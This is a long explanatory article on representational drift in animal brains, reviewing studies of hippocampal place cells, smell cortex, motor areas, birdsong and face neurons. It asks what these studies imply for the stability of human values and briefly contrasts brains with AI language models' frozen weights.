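# Representational drift and neural turnover in brains, and the stability of human values

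## How brains store information and what counts as a value

Representational drift is a gradual change, over days or weeks, in the set of neurons that respond to a place, a smell or a task, and in how they respond, while the task and the animal's behaviour stay the same. Neuroscientists have found it in several parts of the mouse brain, and there is some evidence of it in people. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023) reports it from scans of people who looked at thousands of images over more than thirty sessions. Drift happens alongside neural turnover, the replacement of the brain's parts, mainly its synapses and proteins. Most neurons last about as long as the person does, though most of the protein in them is replaced during that time.

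Yet people keep commitments for decades. Someone who joined a trade union at twenty may still be organising its meetings at seventy, for much the same reasons, although their brain cells have replaced most of their proteins many times. Perhaps the commitment never depended on the particular neurons and other parts that first carried it. Perhaps it did, and something restores it as those parts change. Or the parts that matter may be among the few that last. The explanation may well differ between a mouse's memory of a maze and a person's loyalty to a cause.

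### Neurons, synapses and codes

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other cells. It meets each of them at a synapse, a junction where a spike in one cell makes a spike in the next more or less likely. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the branches where a neuron receives its input. One neuron can have thousands of spines, and stronger synapses tend to be on spines with larger heads. Researchers can see spines appear, swell or vanish under a microscope, so they use them as a visible stand-in for synapses.

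According to the traditional account, the brain stores memories in the pattern of its synaptic strengths. Learning strengthens some connections and weakens others, and the new pattern outlasts the experience. If so, a brain that keeps rebuilding its synapses should keep losing its memories.

A neuron's tuning is the relation between its activity and what it responds to. A place cell fires mostly when the animal is at one spot, while other neurons respond to a particular sight or fire during a particular movement. Single neurons are unreliable. A place cell may stay silent on one visit to its spot and fire strongly on the next. Brains compensate for this with a population code, in which the joint activity of many neurons carries the information. The readout is how later neurons turn that joint activity into a perception, a choice or a movement.

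*Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) gives an example in which two signals can each change while their sum, which represents some feature of the world, stays the same. Suppose a high tone makes two neurons fire ten times between them, 8 and 2 times on Monday and 3 and 7 times on Friday. Someone recording only the first neuron would conclude that the response to the tone had more than halved. But a downstream neuron that adds the two counts would get ten on both days. If Friday's counts were 3 and 2, the sum would be five, and the downstream neuron could respond as before only if its own synapses had changed to compensate. A real population has hundreds or thousands of neurons, so it can change in many more ways without altering any one sum, but many more sums also have to stay correct at once.

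### Following the same cell for weeks

Nobody can see drift without finding the same neurons again on another day, and the methods for doing so are fairly recent.

In calcium imaging, researchers load neurons with a fluorescent indicator that changes brightness with the level of calcium in the cell. Calcium flows in when a neuron spikes, so a flash is an indirect sign of spiking. A two-photon microscope can image individual cells through a glass window in the skull, and *Longitudinal two-photon calcium imaging with ultra-large cranial window for head-fixed mice* reports that it can follow them for many weeks and months. Miniature microscopes worn on the head extend the method to freely moving animals and to deep parts of the brain. A silent neuron may not show up, which makes it look the same as a missing one. A second colour helps to distinguish them. An image described in Centre de Recerca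 Matemàtica's *What memory has to balance* has a red marker in all the neurons and a green one for their activity.

Implanted electrodes detect the spikes themselves, with far better timing, but they give no picture of the cell, so researchers have to recognise a neuron by the shape of its spike across neighbouring recording sites. Van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes*, built software that compares features such as the spike's size, its position on the probe and how fast it fades with distance to compute the probability that two recordings came from one cell. In recordings from mice, spanning up to 235 days with a single probe, the software matched a median of 42 percent of the cells it could have matched between consecutive days. When the researchers took the probe out and put it back each day, so that it had almost no chance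 of recording the same cell twice, the figure was 1.9 percent.

The software from van Beest and colleagues matches neurons across recordings without using their tuning, meaning what they respond to. This matters for studying drift because a method that used tuning would more often match cells whose tuning had not changed, and so make the brain look more stable than it is. Using their software, they found that neurons in the visual cortex kept their tuning for weeks, while responses in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, changed as the mice learned a task.

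Imaging also loses track of cells. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days and could match about half of the cells between any two sessions. They could follow roughly 100/N percent of cells through N sessions, or about 7 percent through all fourteen. Long-run claims about single cells therefore rest on a minority of cells, which may be atypical, since neurons with many large spikes were easier to match in the electrode recordings.

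In *Stars2Cells*, Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026) used imaging to track individual neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in goal-directed action, as six rats pressed a lever for the opioid fentanyl. The population's overall response to a rewarded press persisted across sessions, but almost entirely different neurons produced it. Measuring only the region's total fluorescence would have missed this change. The result depends on matching neurons accurately across sessions, because a missed match looks exactly like a neuron that has dropped out. In simulated recordings, where the true matches were known, their software found 97 percent of them.

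### What counts as drift

Rule and colleagues use "representational drift" for ongoing changes in task-related neural activity without obvious changes in behaviour. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, define it more strictly as a cumulative change in the tuning of a neural population that neither learning nor observed behaviour can fully explain. Because this change accumulates, a readout fixed on the first day will get steadily worse.

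The word "cumulative" separates drift from noise. A neuron's response varies from one trial to the next, but noise scatters around a steady average, and averaging over enough trials removes it. Noise alone would make two sessions differ by about the same amount whether three days or six weeks lay between them. Peters and colleagues found something else. The correlation between the population's activity in two sessions was 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for the most distant ones. The curve that fitted best was

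ρ(Δt) = A·e^(−Δt/τ)

where ρ is the correlation between sessions that lie Δt apart. A, the correlation that the curve gives for no gap at all, was about 0.5. The time constant τ, in which the correlation falls to 37 percent of its starting value, was about 9.5 sessions, or roughly a month. Noise presumably explains much of why A is so far below 1. The decline with time is the drift.

Learning is harder to separate from drift. A mouse's neurons should change while it is still getting better at a maze, so experimenters wait until its performance levels off. Micou and O'Leary also exclude changes that let a population represent the same thing more precisely or with fewer neurons. But the mouse learns other things between sessions, probably with some of the same neurons, and Rule and colleagues suggest that part of what looks like drift comes from that learning. Drift "without learning" can therefore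 only mean drift without further learning of the task under study.

Forgetting shows in behaviour, as when a mouse no longer turns the right way. In drift, the memory survives, but different neurons are active when the animal recalls it (*Memory engram stability and flexibility*, 2024). Forgetting and drift could still share a cause, though the two ideas that follow are so far conjectures. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, suggest that the random synaptic changes that shift neurons' tuning may also make memories fade with time. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, propose that drift might clear out associations an animal has stopped using.

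The most troublesome rival explanation is that behaviour changed and nobody noticed. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) had fourteen adults look freely at images in six sessions over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more people's gaze patterns differed. That alone could make a neuron in the visual cortex respond differently, even if its tuning hadn't changed. Peters and colleagues could partly address this problem in their mice because they had measured position, speed, acceleration and the force of the animal's head against the apparatus. When they statistically removed the influence of these, τ rose from 9.5 sessions to 11.4, so the drift was slightly slower but still present. Behaviour that nobody measured could still be responsible, and Driscoll and colleagues concede that such confounds are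 difficult to rule out completely.

Neuroscientists have not settled on a definition of representational drift. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes an April 2023 meeting of about a hundred neuroscientists, where five voted at the start that drift was largely a measurement artefact or a product of weak statistics. By the end nobody firmly held that view, but people still disagreed about what the term covers. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objected to using it for every departure from constant responses, since adapting is what brains do. Researchers also measure drift in different ways, so a "drift rate" from one laboratory may not be comparable with a rate from another. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) lists four common measures: how similar firing rates stay, how far a neuron's preferred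 stimulus moves, how many neurons fade in and out, and how badly a decoder (a program that guesses the stimulus from neural activity) fitted to one day's data performs on later days.

### Three things called value

Neuroscientists, economists and psychologists all write about value, and they mean different things by it.

Reward value is how good or bad an animal expects an outcome to be. A mouse can't report what it expects, so experimenters infer reward value from its behavior, such as which of two spouts it licks, how hard it works for a drop of sugar water, or whether it freezes at a sound that used to come before a shock.

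A person's particular preferences are for one specific thing over another, such as tea over coffee or one candidate over another. People can report these preferences, and their choices often reveal them. A single bad experience, such as getting sick from an oyster, can reverse a preference.

Personal values are the broad goals a person treats as important in life, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others. Psychologists mostly measure them with questionnaires, sometimes repeated years apart. One value can shape many preferences, and a stable value can cause a preference to change. For example, someone who cares about the suffering of animals may give up a favourite dish after learning how farmers produce its ingredients.

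Evidence about one of these senses of "value" does not automatically apply to another. If the neurons that signal sugar water in a mouse keep their tuning for a month, that does not show that a woman's concern for justice rests on equally steady neurons. Her concern would also be no less stable if the mouse's neurons had drifted. Similarly, we cannot tell from a questionnaire score that holds for ten years which cells were active when she filled in the form. These kinds of value may be connected, because people have reward circuits related to those of mice, and what someone finds rewarding presumably influences what they come to care about. But the connection needs its own evidence, ideally from studies that measure both reward signals and personal values in the same people.

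Here, "value change" means a lasting change in reward values or personal values. If a thirsty mouse drinks its fill and stops working for water, this is not a value change, because the mouse will work for water again when it is thirsty. A change in the neurons that carry a value is also not a value change unless the value itself changes.

### Parts, code and behaviour

A brain can be stable at the level of its parts (proteins, spines, synapses, whole cells), its code (the tuning of neurons and the joint activity of populations) or its behaviour, which for people includes what they say matters to them. One level can stay stable while another changes. A neuron can replace every protein in a synapse with another of the same kind without changing its tuning. Tuning can shift while the animal goes on choosing correctly. A mouse that has drunk its fill behaves quite differently from when it was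 thirsty, though nearly all its synapses are the same.

The code can change in one respect and stay the same in another. Eppler and colleagues compare it to a circle of points drawn on a chess pawn. When the pawn is turned, the coordinates of the points change, but the distances between them stay the same. Recordings from the auditory cortex of mice show a similar pattern. Over several days, individual neurons changed their responses to a set of fifteen tones, but pairs of tones that had evoked similar activity across the population mostly continued to do so.

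For any case, one can ask what changed, what stayed the same and what kept it stable. Rule and colleagues argue that stability needs an explanation. The redundancy in a population code can absorb change for a while, but changes add up, and eventually something has to correct them. In a maze, the correction could come from the reward after each correct turn or from rehearsal while the animal rests. Eppler and colleagues propose that the brain keeps relearning the same relations through continued exposure to the same surroundings. Habits, friends and public promises might also help keep a person's values stable, but whether any of these does so is an empirical question.

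An AI language model differs from a brain even in its parts. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns text into more text. They are frozen if nothing changes them after training. Its context is the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its instructions and its own earlier actions. The context keeps changing even when the weights are frozen.

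## Place cells in the mouse hippocampus

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each half of the brain. People need it to remember particular events, such as what happened at breakfast, and in animals its activity also tracks where they are. Many of the main neurons in CA1, one of its regions, are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. As a mouse runs along a corridor, its place cells fire one after another. Their fields overlap and together cover the whole corridor, so someone who knows the fields can tell roughly where the mouse is from which cells are active. In a different enclosure, some of the same cells fire at new spots and others stop firing, so each place has its own map.

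Neuroscientists long expected the map of a familiar place to stay the same, and Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, describe this as the traditional view. Much of the evidence for it came from electrodes, which could follow only a few dozen cells, usually for a week or less. But electrodes also gave an early sign of change, in an experiment by Mankin and colleagues described in the review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*. They put animals in the same box eight times over two and a quarter days, and firing rates in CA1 moved steadily further from those of the first session. Rates in CA3, a neighbouring region, changed less, while CA2 cells changed most.

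### The 2013 experiment

Researchers at Stanford University then followed far more cells for far longer. Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, said in Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain* that their 2013 result "blew everyone's mind". They trained mice to run back and forth on an 84-centimetre straight track and imaged CA1 in ten sessions over 45 days, using head-mounted microscopes that each weighed under two grams. The main analysis covered 2,960 cells in four mice. A cell counted as having a place field only if its activity carried statistically significant information about the mouse's position, and about a fifth of the cells in a session met this criterion.

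The map as a whole looked much the same each day. About 31 percent of the cells were active in each session, and the fields covered the track in the same way on day 35 as on day 5. But the cells in the map kept changing. More than half of them were active in only one or two of the ten sessions, and fewer than 3 percent were active in all ten. A cell with a place field in one session had about a 25 percent chance of having one five days later, and about a 15 percent chance thirty days later.

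When a cell returned to the map, its place field was usually near its old location. The median shift was 3.5 centimetres, compared with a median field width of 24 centimetres. Drift on this track therefore consisted mainly of cells entering and leaving the map, with very little movement of fields along the track.

The Stanford group also tested whether the remaining overlap was enough to locate the mouse. They trained a decoder on one day's recordings and ran it on another's. Its median error was nearly always under 7 centimetres when it was trained and tested on the same day, and stayed within about 13 centimetres when the training data were thirty days old. The decoder used only cells with a place field on both days, which the researchers could identify because they already had the second day's recordings. The stable minority of cells therefore still carried the mouse's position, but this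 leaves open how neurons receiving their signals could distinguish them from the rest. *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, a conference abstract, reports that in a task where animals had to alternate between routes, decoders of a different type found position accurately within a session but failed across days.

Some of the turnover may have come from the method. The fluorescent indicator used in 2013 showed bursts of spikes well but often missed single spikes, and the average place cell lit up on only about one in six passes through its place field. A cell that fired weakly one day could easily look silent. But such misses can't explain why the overlap was lower after thirty days than after five.

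### Did the mice behave differently?

A more serious objection was that the mice or their surroundings had changed in ways nobody noticed. Live Science mentions smells and sounds as possible causes. A mouse might also have run faster or been more alert on some days.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, showed that changes in behaviour can easily look like drift, though their evidence came mostly from the visual cortex. They reanalysed public recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory of mice watching the same thirty-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart. Responses to the film were less similar between the blocks than within them, as they would be with drift. But the difference was largest in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, changed most between the blocks. In mice that behaved much the same in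 both blocks, the responses stayed fairly stable, although just as much time had passed.

Sadeh and Clopath compared two ways arousal might do this. If it amplified neurons' responses to the film, its effect should have been strongest in the neurons that responded most reliably, but they found no such relation in the visual cortex. The data better fit a model in which arousal adds its own signal to each neuron's activity. An experimenter who accounted only for the film would then mistake a regular effect of arousal for a change in the neurons' tuning. The recordings lasted only hours, so they can't show that arousal explains a decline over weeks. The same effect appeared in the hippocampus, but the experiment tested responses to a film, not place fields.

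Bats gave the critics much more direct evidence. In *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022) fitted seven Egyptian fruit bats with wireless microscopes and used sixteen cameras to track them as they flew around a room for puréed fruit. Each bat developed its own routes and flew them with great precision. Of 4,731 flights, 73 percent followed a repeated route. Most of the neurons that the team could track fired at the same points along the same route for days and weeks, even when the bat had not flown it for several days.

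The average correlation between a neuron's activity on different days still fell slightly, by about 0.02 per day. But the flights also varied a little, and neurons varied more on the less regular routes. The team then simulated how neurons with fixed place fields would respond to the bats' real flight paths. The simulated neurons seemed to drift in much the same way as the real ones.

Two of the bats also flew with the lights on, then off, then on again. When the team compared only flights along routes the bats used in both light and dark, the neural code was as stable between the two conditions as within either one. The neurons appeared to have a different map in the dark when the team averaged over all flights, because the bats preferred different routes in the dark.

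Liberti and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between bats and mice. The hippocampal code may be less stable in mice, and it does seem more stable in rats than in mice. Or mice may move less regularly than bats, in which case experimenters should find a stable code in mice too when they record during sufficiently regular movement.

### A corridor that stayed the same

In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), Dombeck's laboratory had mice run on a treadmill while five screens around them showed a virtual track. A nose cone supplied pine-scented air, white noise masked outside sounds, and the cone and drinking water were in the same position every day. The team could also change the brightness of the screens or the amount of scent to test whether such differences affected the drift. They recorded neurons in CA1 with a two-photon microscope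 as the mice ran.

The map still changed. Of the 391 place cells the team found in six mice on day 1, only 164 (41.9 percent) had the same place fields on day 5, according to the passage of the paper that Simmons (2025) quotes in *Memories Of Places “Drift” In The Brain*. Differences in the surroundings or in behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Dombeck had expected memories to be more stable under these conditions and told Simmons he was "quite surprised".

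The 41.9 percent shouldn't be compared with the 25 percent overlap from 2013, because the two groups used different microscopes and counted different things. The drift rates under different conditions matter more for the objection. If small differences in smell or running had caused most of the drift, removing them should have slowed it. This result can't exclude a small effect, and a virtual corridor controls what the mouse senses but not how alert it is. Still, the critics now have to base their explanation on something inside the animal. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* also reports drift in a virtual corridor, over six days, while the proportions of active cells, place cells and silent cells stayed constant.

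These results make the bat finding harder to extend to mice, though they don't overturn it. The mouse code drifts even on a treadmill in an unchanging corridor, where the route is about as fixed as it can be. A difference between species now seems the more likely explanation, though it may not be the only one. The bats flew for food along routes they chose, and Liberti and colleagues acknowledge that task engagement accounts for some of the variation in place-cell stability.

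In the virtual corridor, some place cells drifted much less than others. The best predictor of drift was excitability, which is how readily a neuron fires when it receives input. More excitable cells drifted less. The Stanford group had found no relation between how active a cell was and how many sessions it appeared in. Both findings can be right because a cell's activity depends on its input as well as its excitability. Excitability may also influence drift as well as predict it. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* describes a model in which changes in excitability are enough to make neurons drop in and out of a code.

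Hippocampal neurons become less excitable with age, and Dombeck suggests that keeping them excitable might preserve memory in older people. This assumes that more stable place cells mean better memory, which is not obvious if mice with no memory problem lose so many of their place fields in five days.

### Experience, time and sleep

Other groups have studied what speeds up or slows drift. Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2022), in *Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus*, let mice run on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. The longer the mice spent running on a track, the more its map changed, regardless of the time between visits. The preprint's title refers to drift in general, but the published version, *Active experience, not time, determines within day representational drift*, limits the claim to changes within a day.

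Elapsed time does matter over longer periods. Lee and Brandon discuss a companion experiment in which mice explored two familiar places over several weeks, one every two days and the other every four. Elapsed time mainly predicted changes in how much the cells fired, while experience mainly predicted changes in where they fired. The changes in firing rate were common to both places, but the changes in tuning were specific to one. Lee and Brandon suggest that the time-related changes could come from passive causes such as molecular turnover or noise at synapses, and the experience-related changes from the plasticity that accompanies learning.

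They also think the behavioural objection could still apply, because an active mouse varies its behaviour, so more experience also means more variation. Both teams checked several measures of behaviour, and these did not explain their results. Separately, some of what Khatib and colleagues saw may not have been drift. As the mice gained experience, the number of place cells fell while the information about position rose. This looks like a map that is still becoming more efficient, and Micou and O'Leary's strict definition of drift excludes such improvements.

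If learning on the track changes its map, learning somewhere else might change it too, because the same neurons take part in many maps. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, tested this by putting mice in a novel environment for an hour after each visit to a familiar track. The map of the track drifted less, although they had expected it to drift more. To explain this, they treat each possible pattern of activity across the neurons as a point in a space. In their model, each memory occupies an area of this space and can drift only into parts that other memories don't occupy, so having more memories would leave each one less room to drift. The result fits this model, but it might also fit others.

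Sleep can also change the code. Bollmann, Baracskay and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep stages antagonistically modulate reactivation drift*, recorded from CA1 in three rats for about 24 hours at a time. The rats learned where rewards were on a board, rested for 16 to 20 hours, and then went back to find them again. During rest and sleep, groups of hippocampal neurons that were active together in a task become active together again, which neuroscientists call reactivation. The researchers gave each reactivation a negative score if it looked more like the activity during learning, and a positive score if it looked more like the activity during the next day's recall. The average score began negative, rose through the rest period and became positive after seven or eight hours, so part of the next day's code was present before the rats returned to the board.

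The score tended to rise in non-REM periods, which here included quiet rest as well as slow-wave sleep, and to fall in REM sleep. These rises and falls largely cancelled out, and their combined size was roughly a hundred times the net change over the whole rest period. About a quarter of the cells kept the same firing rate from learning to recall, and their reactivations did not drift. But changes in firing rate did not fully explain the drift, which remained when the team randomly removed spikes to keep each cell's average rate constant through the rest period.

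The study used only three rats. They had just learned new reward locations, so some of the reorganisation could have come from storing that memory. The researchers also observed the sleep stages without altering them. They would need to shorten or lengthen REM sleep to show that REM itself limits drift.

### One word for several processes

Two years before the virtual-reality result came out, the handful of sceptics at the April 2023 Janelia meeting had already given up the idea that drift was an artefact. Attendees still disagreed about what drift is. According to The Transmitter, some voted for an unavoidable side effect of ongoing learning, while others thought it was a way of encoding information. David Leopold thought the term was too broad and complained that it had people who study fundamentally different systems "talking past each other".

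The hippocampal experiments lend some support to that complaint, even within one small region. In one experiment, "drift" means a change in firing rates that comes with time and affects two places at once. In another, it means a change in the map of a single track, and the change grows with running. Bollmann and colleagues use it for what happens to reactivated activity overnight. A cause of one of these changes need not cause the others. If adapting is simply what brains do, as Leopold argues, the bats' steady neurons need explaining at least as much as the mice's changing ones.

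There is now good evidence that the mouse's CA1 code changes over days, but the evidence that a single process causes the change is weak.

### Reducing drift from the dentate gyrus

The dentate gyrus is a part of the hippocampus upstream of CA1, and neuroscientists think its granule cells help to distinguish similar experiences. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) inhibited these cells while mice repeatedly ran through familiar virtual environments. Drift in CA1 fell markedly, which would be unlikely if drift were simply a result of noisy CA1 neurons. Earlier experiments had changed what the animal sensed or did in order to change the drift, but this one changed only the activity of the granule cells.

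An earlier version of the work, *Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization by dentate gyrus granule cells*, reports that inhibiting granule cells made CA1 maps more stable in familiar environments but not in new ones. Inhibiting mossy cells, another type of neuron in the dentate gyrus, made maps less stable in new environments but not in familiar ones. Mossy cells therefore seem to help new maps stabilize, while granule cells seem to help established maps change. The stabilizing effect of inhibiting granule cells is probably not a general result of disturbing the dentate gyrus.

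The revised version of October 2026 adds that drift was concentrated around transitions between episodes rather than building up continuously during an experience. This is also hard to explain by simple noise, which should accumulate all the time. It is in slight tension with Khatib and colleagues' finding that a map changes more the longer a mouse runs. Perhaps a longer run leads to a larger change at the next transition, but testing this would require varying the length of visits and the number of transitions separately.

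Inhibitory neurons also seem to influence the balance between flexibility and stability. Pérez-Montoyo, Caramés and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, report that inhibition within the dentate gyrus shifts the hippocampus between sensitivity to small differences and consistency. In CA1, *Hippocampal OLM interneurons regulate CA1 place cell plasticity and remapping* reports that activity in one class of inhibitory neuron makes maps of new environments last longer, and that these maps otherwise drift faster than maps of familiar ones.

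It is less clear why a brain would promote drift, but Rubin, Geva and colleagues (2015) proposed a plausible reason in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*: the changing set of active cells could record when something happened. Their mice ran on one track in the morning and another in the afternoon, every other day for two weeks. The tracks differed in shape, floor, smell and the flavour of the water reward. The set of active cells changed over time in a way that did not depend on the track, while the place fields stayed where they were. In principle, the fields could therefore indicate where the mouse had been, and the set of active cells could indicate when.

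Place cell activity could change over time and still distinguish places. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that the maps of several enclosures all changed over weeks, but the differences between the maps kept the same structure. According to McGill University's *Brandon Lab new findings suggest that neural representations in our memory system*, the enclosures were similar to one another, so the finding may not hold for places that differ more.

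The experiments support the idea that drift is regulated better than the idea that it helps to separate similar episodes. GoodSmith and colleagues changed the input to CA1 and drift fell, which is direct evidence that upstream cells help to control it. The drift did not vanish, so some of it may still be noise. The idea that drift helps to separate episodes rests mainly on what granule cells are thought to do and on researchers' ability to tell one visit from another in the recordings, but a mouse may not use that information. To test this, researchers could inhibit the granule cells and see whether mice become worse at telling visits to the same place apart.

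If drift does have this purpose, it is useful for remembering events, because two runs down the same corridor should leave slightly different memory traces. A mouse has no comparable reason to change how it stores the value of sugar water from one day to the next. Drift in CA1 is therefore weak evidence that the neurons that signal reward also drift.

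## Smell cortex compared with motor and face areas

Drift seems to serve no purpose in a smell area, because the smell of a fox means the same thing to a mouse from month to month. The wiring of the smell system also led neuroscientists to expect stability. Each sensory neuron in the nose carries one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type connect to the same few spots in the olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell. Fibres from the bulb spread in no apparent order across the piriform cortex, the primary smell area of the cortex. Each odour activates its own widely spread set of piriform neurons, and many researchers thought this set identified the odour.

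### A month of smells

Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, tested whether the same set of neurons keeps responding to an odour over time. They cemented a probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull and followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days the mice, which had no task, smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each. The tracking looks reliable, because the shape of a neuron's spike on the last day had a median correlation of 0.97 with its shape on the first, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day.

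Only 2.8 percent of the neurons kept stable responses to the whole set of odours. Within a day, the strength of a neuron's response to an odour predicted its strength on other trials almost perfectly (R² = 0.94, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none). R² fell to 0.52 after eight days, 0.31 after sixteen and 0.08 after thirty-two. By the last day, a decoder trained on the first day did little better than guessing. When it used only the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 33 percent (guessing would score 25). Training it on several earlier days at once did not help.

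The team also expressed drift as an angle. They treated the population's response to an odour as an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron, so identical responses are 0° apart and unrelated ones 90°. The arrows turned by about 1° per day. A fitted curve approached 89.4°, where responses are almost completely unrelated, with a time constant of 28.3 days. The angles between different odours also changed, whereas the relations between tones in the auditory cortex mostly survived. But the odours were chemically very different, so their responses may have had little shared structure to preserve.

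Schoonover and colleagues then looked for something that would slow the drift. Pairing an odour with a foot shock had no detectable effect. The five mice that received the shock kept fleeing from the odour throughout the experiment, yet their response to it drifted by 1.2° per day, compared with 1.0° for neutral odours, which is well within the margin of error. Daily exposure did slow the drift. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° per day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar ones. Losing neurons or mixing them up can't explain this gap, because both figures come from the same neurons in the same sessions. In another group, daily exposure stopped after sixteen days, and responses to the familiar odours then drifted as fast as responses to the unfamiliar ones, at 1.0° per day.

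Schoonover and colleagues compare the piriform cortex to a scratch pad that learns quickly and keeps overwriting itself. A more stable area downstream might store what it learns. Or other areas may identify odours, since the olfactory bulb also sends signals directly to several of them, including some that link smells to good or bad outcomes. Both ideas are compatible with the mice's lasting fear of the odour that had been paired with a shock.

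The olfactory bulb seems steadier than the piriform cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over months, even though the rodent bulb gains new neurons throughout life (*Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*). However, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation*, reanalysed recordings from mice that smelled the same odours repeatedly over seven to nine days. They found that the bulb's responses weakened and drifted, while the relations between odours stayed stable. Some piriform drift could therefore come from the bulb, but this would not by itself explain why relations between odours changed in the piriform cortex.

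### Movements, songs and faces

Rats making a practised movement gave a very different result. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (2022), Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own way of moving and kept to it. The team recorded neurons around the clock for weeks, in the motor cortex of three rats and the dorsolateral striatum of the other three. The dorsolateral striatum is a deeper area that the rats need for this skill. The team worked out when each neuron fired during the movement and compared this timing from day to day.

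The profiles of neurons recorded for at least two weeks stayed highly similar. When the team included every neuron recorded for four days or more, the median time constant was 87 days in the striatum and 29 in the motor cortex. Neurons recorded for longer appeared more stable. Hunger, hormones and attention rise and fall within limits, so their effects can look like drift over a few days but largely average out over a month. Correcting for this raised the estimates to 103 days in the striatum and 75 in the motor cortex.

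Even the remaining drift may have come largely from changes in the rats' behaviour. Their forelimb movements changed slightly over the weeks, and neural activity tended to differ more between days when the movements differed more. The correlation between these neural and movement changes averaged 0.30 in the striatum and 0.25 in the motor cortex. Simulated neurons with a fixed relation to the movement gave correlations of 0.38 and 0.22, respectively, so the real neurons behaved much as they would in a circuit that did not drift.

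The striatum provides better evidence of stability than the motor cortex does. Rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever presses but not to perform them afterwards, so its steady activity could partly reflect steady signals from the moving body. The same problem affects the team's finding that activity was stable while rats shook themselves like wet dogs, because circuits further downstream generate that movement. *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* also found stable movement tuning over at least twenty days, but it used some of the same data, so it is not independent support.

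Other motor studies have produced conflicting results. Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues (2017), in *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations*, describe monkeys whose neurons changed their preferred reaching direction even after the reaches had become highly regular, and similar experiments in which the neurons varied much less. They also describe a mouse study in which a decoder of motor cortex activity became steadily less accurate over time. They suggest that the results may differ because some animals had learned the task better than others, or because the researchers recorded at different depths in the cortex.

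Birdsong should be an easier test, because an adult zebra finch sings one song for life and varies its timing by less than 2 percent. In the brain area HVC, each neuron active during the song fires a short burst at one or a few fixed moments. Using head-mounted microscopes, Liberti (who later led the bat study) and colleagues reported in 2016 that the activity of many of these neurons changed within five days while the population's average activity stayed the same. Katlowitz, Picardo and Long (2018), in *Stable Sequential Activity Underlying the Maintenance of a Precisely Executed Skilled Behavior*, followed 339 neurons in eight birds for between 2 and 57 days with a two-photon microscope, which separates neurons at different depths much better.

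Katlowitz and colleagues found almost no change. Of the 333 neurons they could analyse, 96.4 percent kept the same number of bursts, and only 1.7 percent of burst times were clearly out of place. Burst timing typically varied by 13 milliseconds between days, about 1.5 percent of the song, and the deviations did not grow with time. They suspect that the earlier study sometimes mistook one neuron for another. This seems likelier, since it is hard to see how such mistakes could produce bursts that return to the same few milliseconds for weeks. About 200 HVC neurons are active at any moment of the song, so the population could swap neurons without spoiling it. Because the bursts stayed stable anyway, this redundancy evidently does not cause drift, though it may permit it.

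The longest-lasting example of stable responses comes from face neurons in monkeys, which kept the same responses for up to a year in a 2014 study described by The Transmitter. Timothy O'Leary suggests that a monkey may need a more stable code for faces than a rodent does. But face neurons' responses can still change with learning. *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization* followed 139 neurons in a face area for between 7 and 37 days and reports that their responses changed progressively as new images became familiar. Micou and O'Leary's definition of drift excludes changes due to learning, but these changes mean that a neuron can go on preferring faces while its response to a particular face changes.

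### Two rates of change in the same neuron

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, found a similar split without any obvious learning. Once a week for five to seven weeks, they showed twelve mice moving stripes at twelve orientations and then a thirty-second film, repeated thirty times. Of the neurons tuned to orientation, 96 percent still preferred an orientation within one step of their original one. Responses to the film changed far more. A neuron might stop responding to one moment of the film and start responding to another, often gradually over several weeks.

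To compare the two, Marks and Goard calculated a drift index:

RDI = (r_within − r_between) / (r_within + r_between)

Here r_within is the correlation between a neuron's responses to repeats in one session, and r_between is the correlation between repeats in different sessions. If both are 0.6, the index is 0 and the neuron has not changed. If r_between alone falls to 0.2, the index is 0.5. Dividing by the sum allows a fair comparison between neurons that respond reliably and those that don't.

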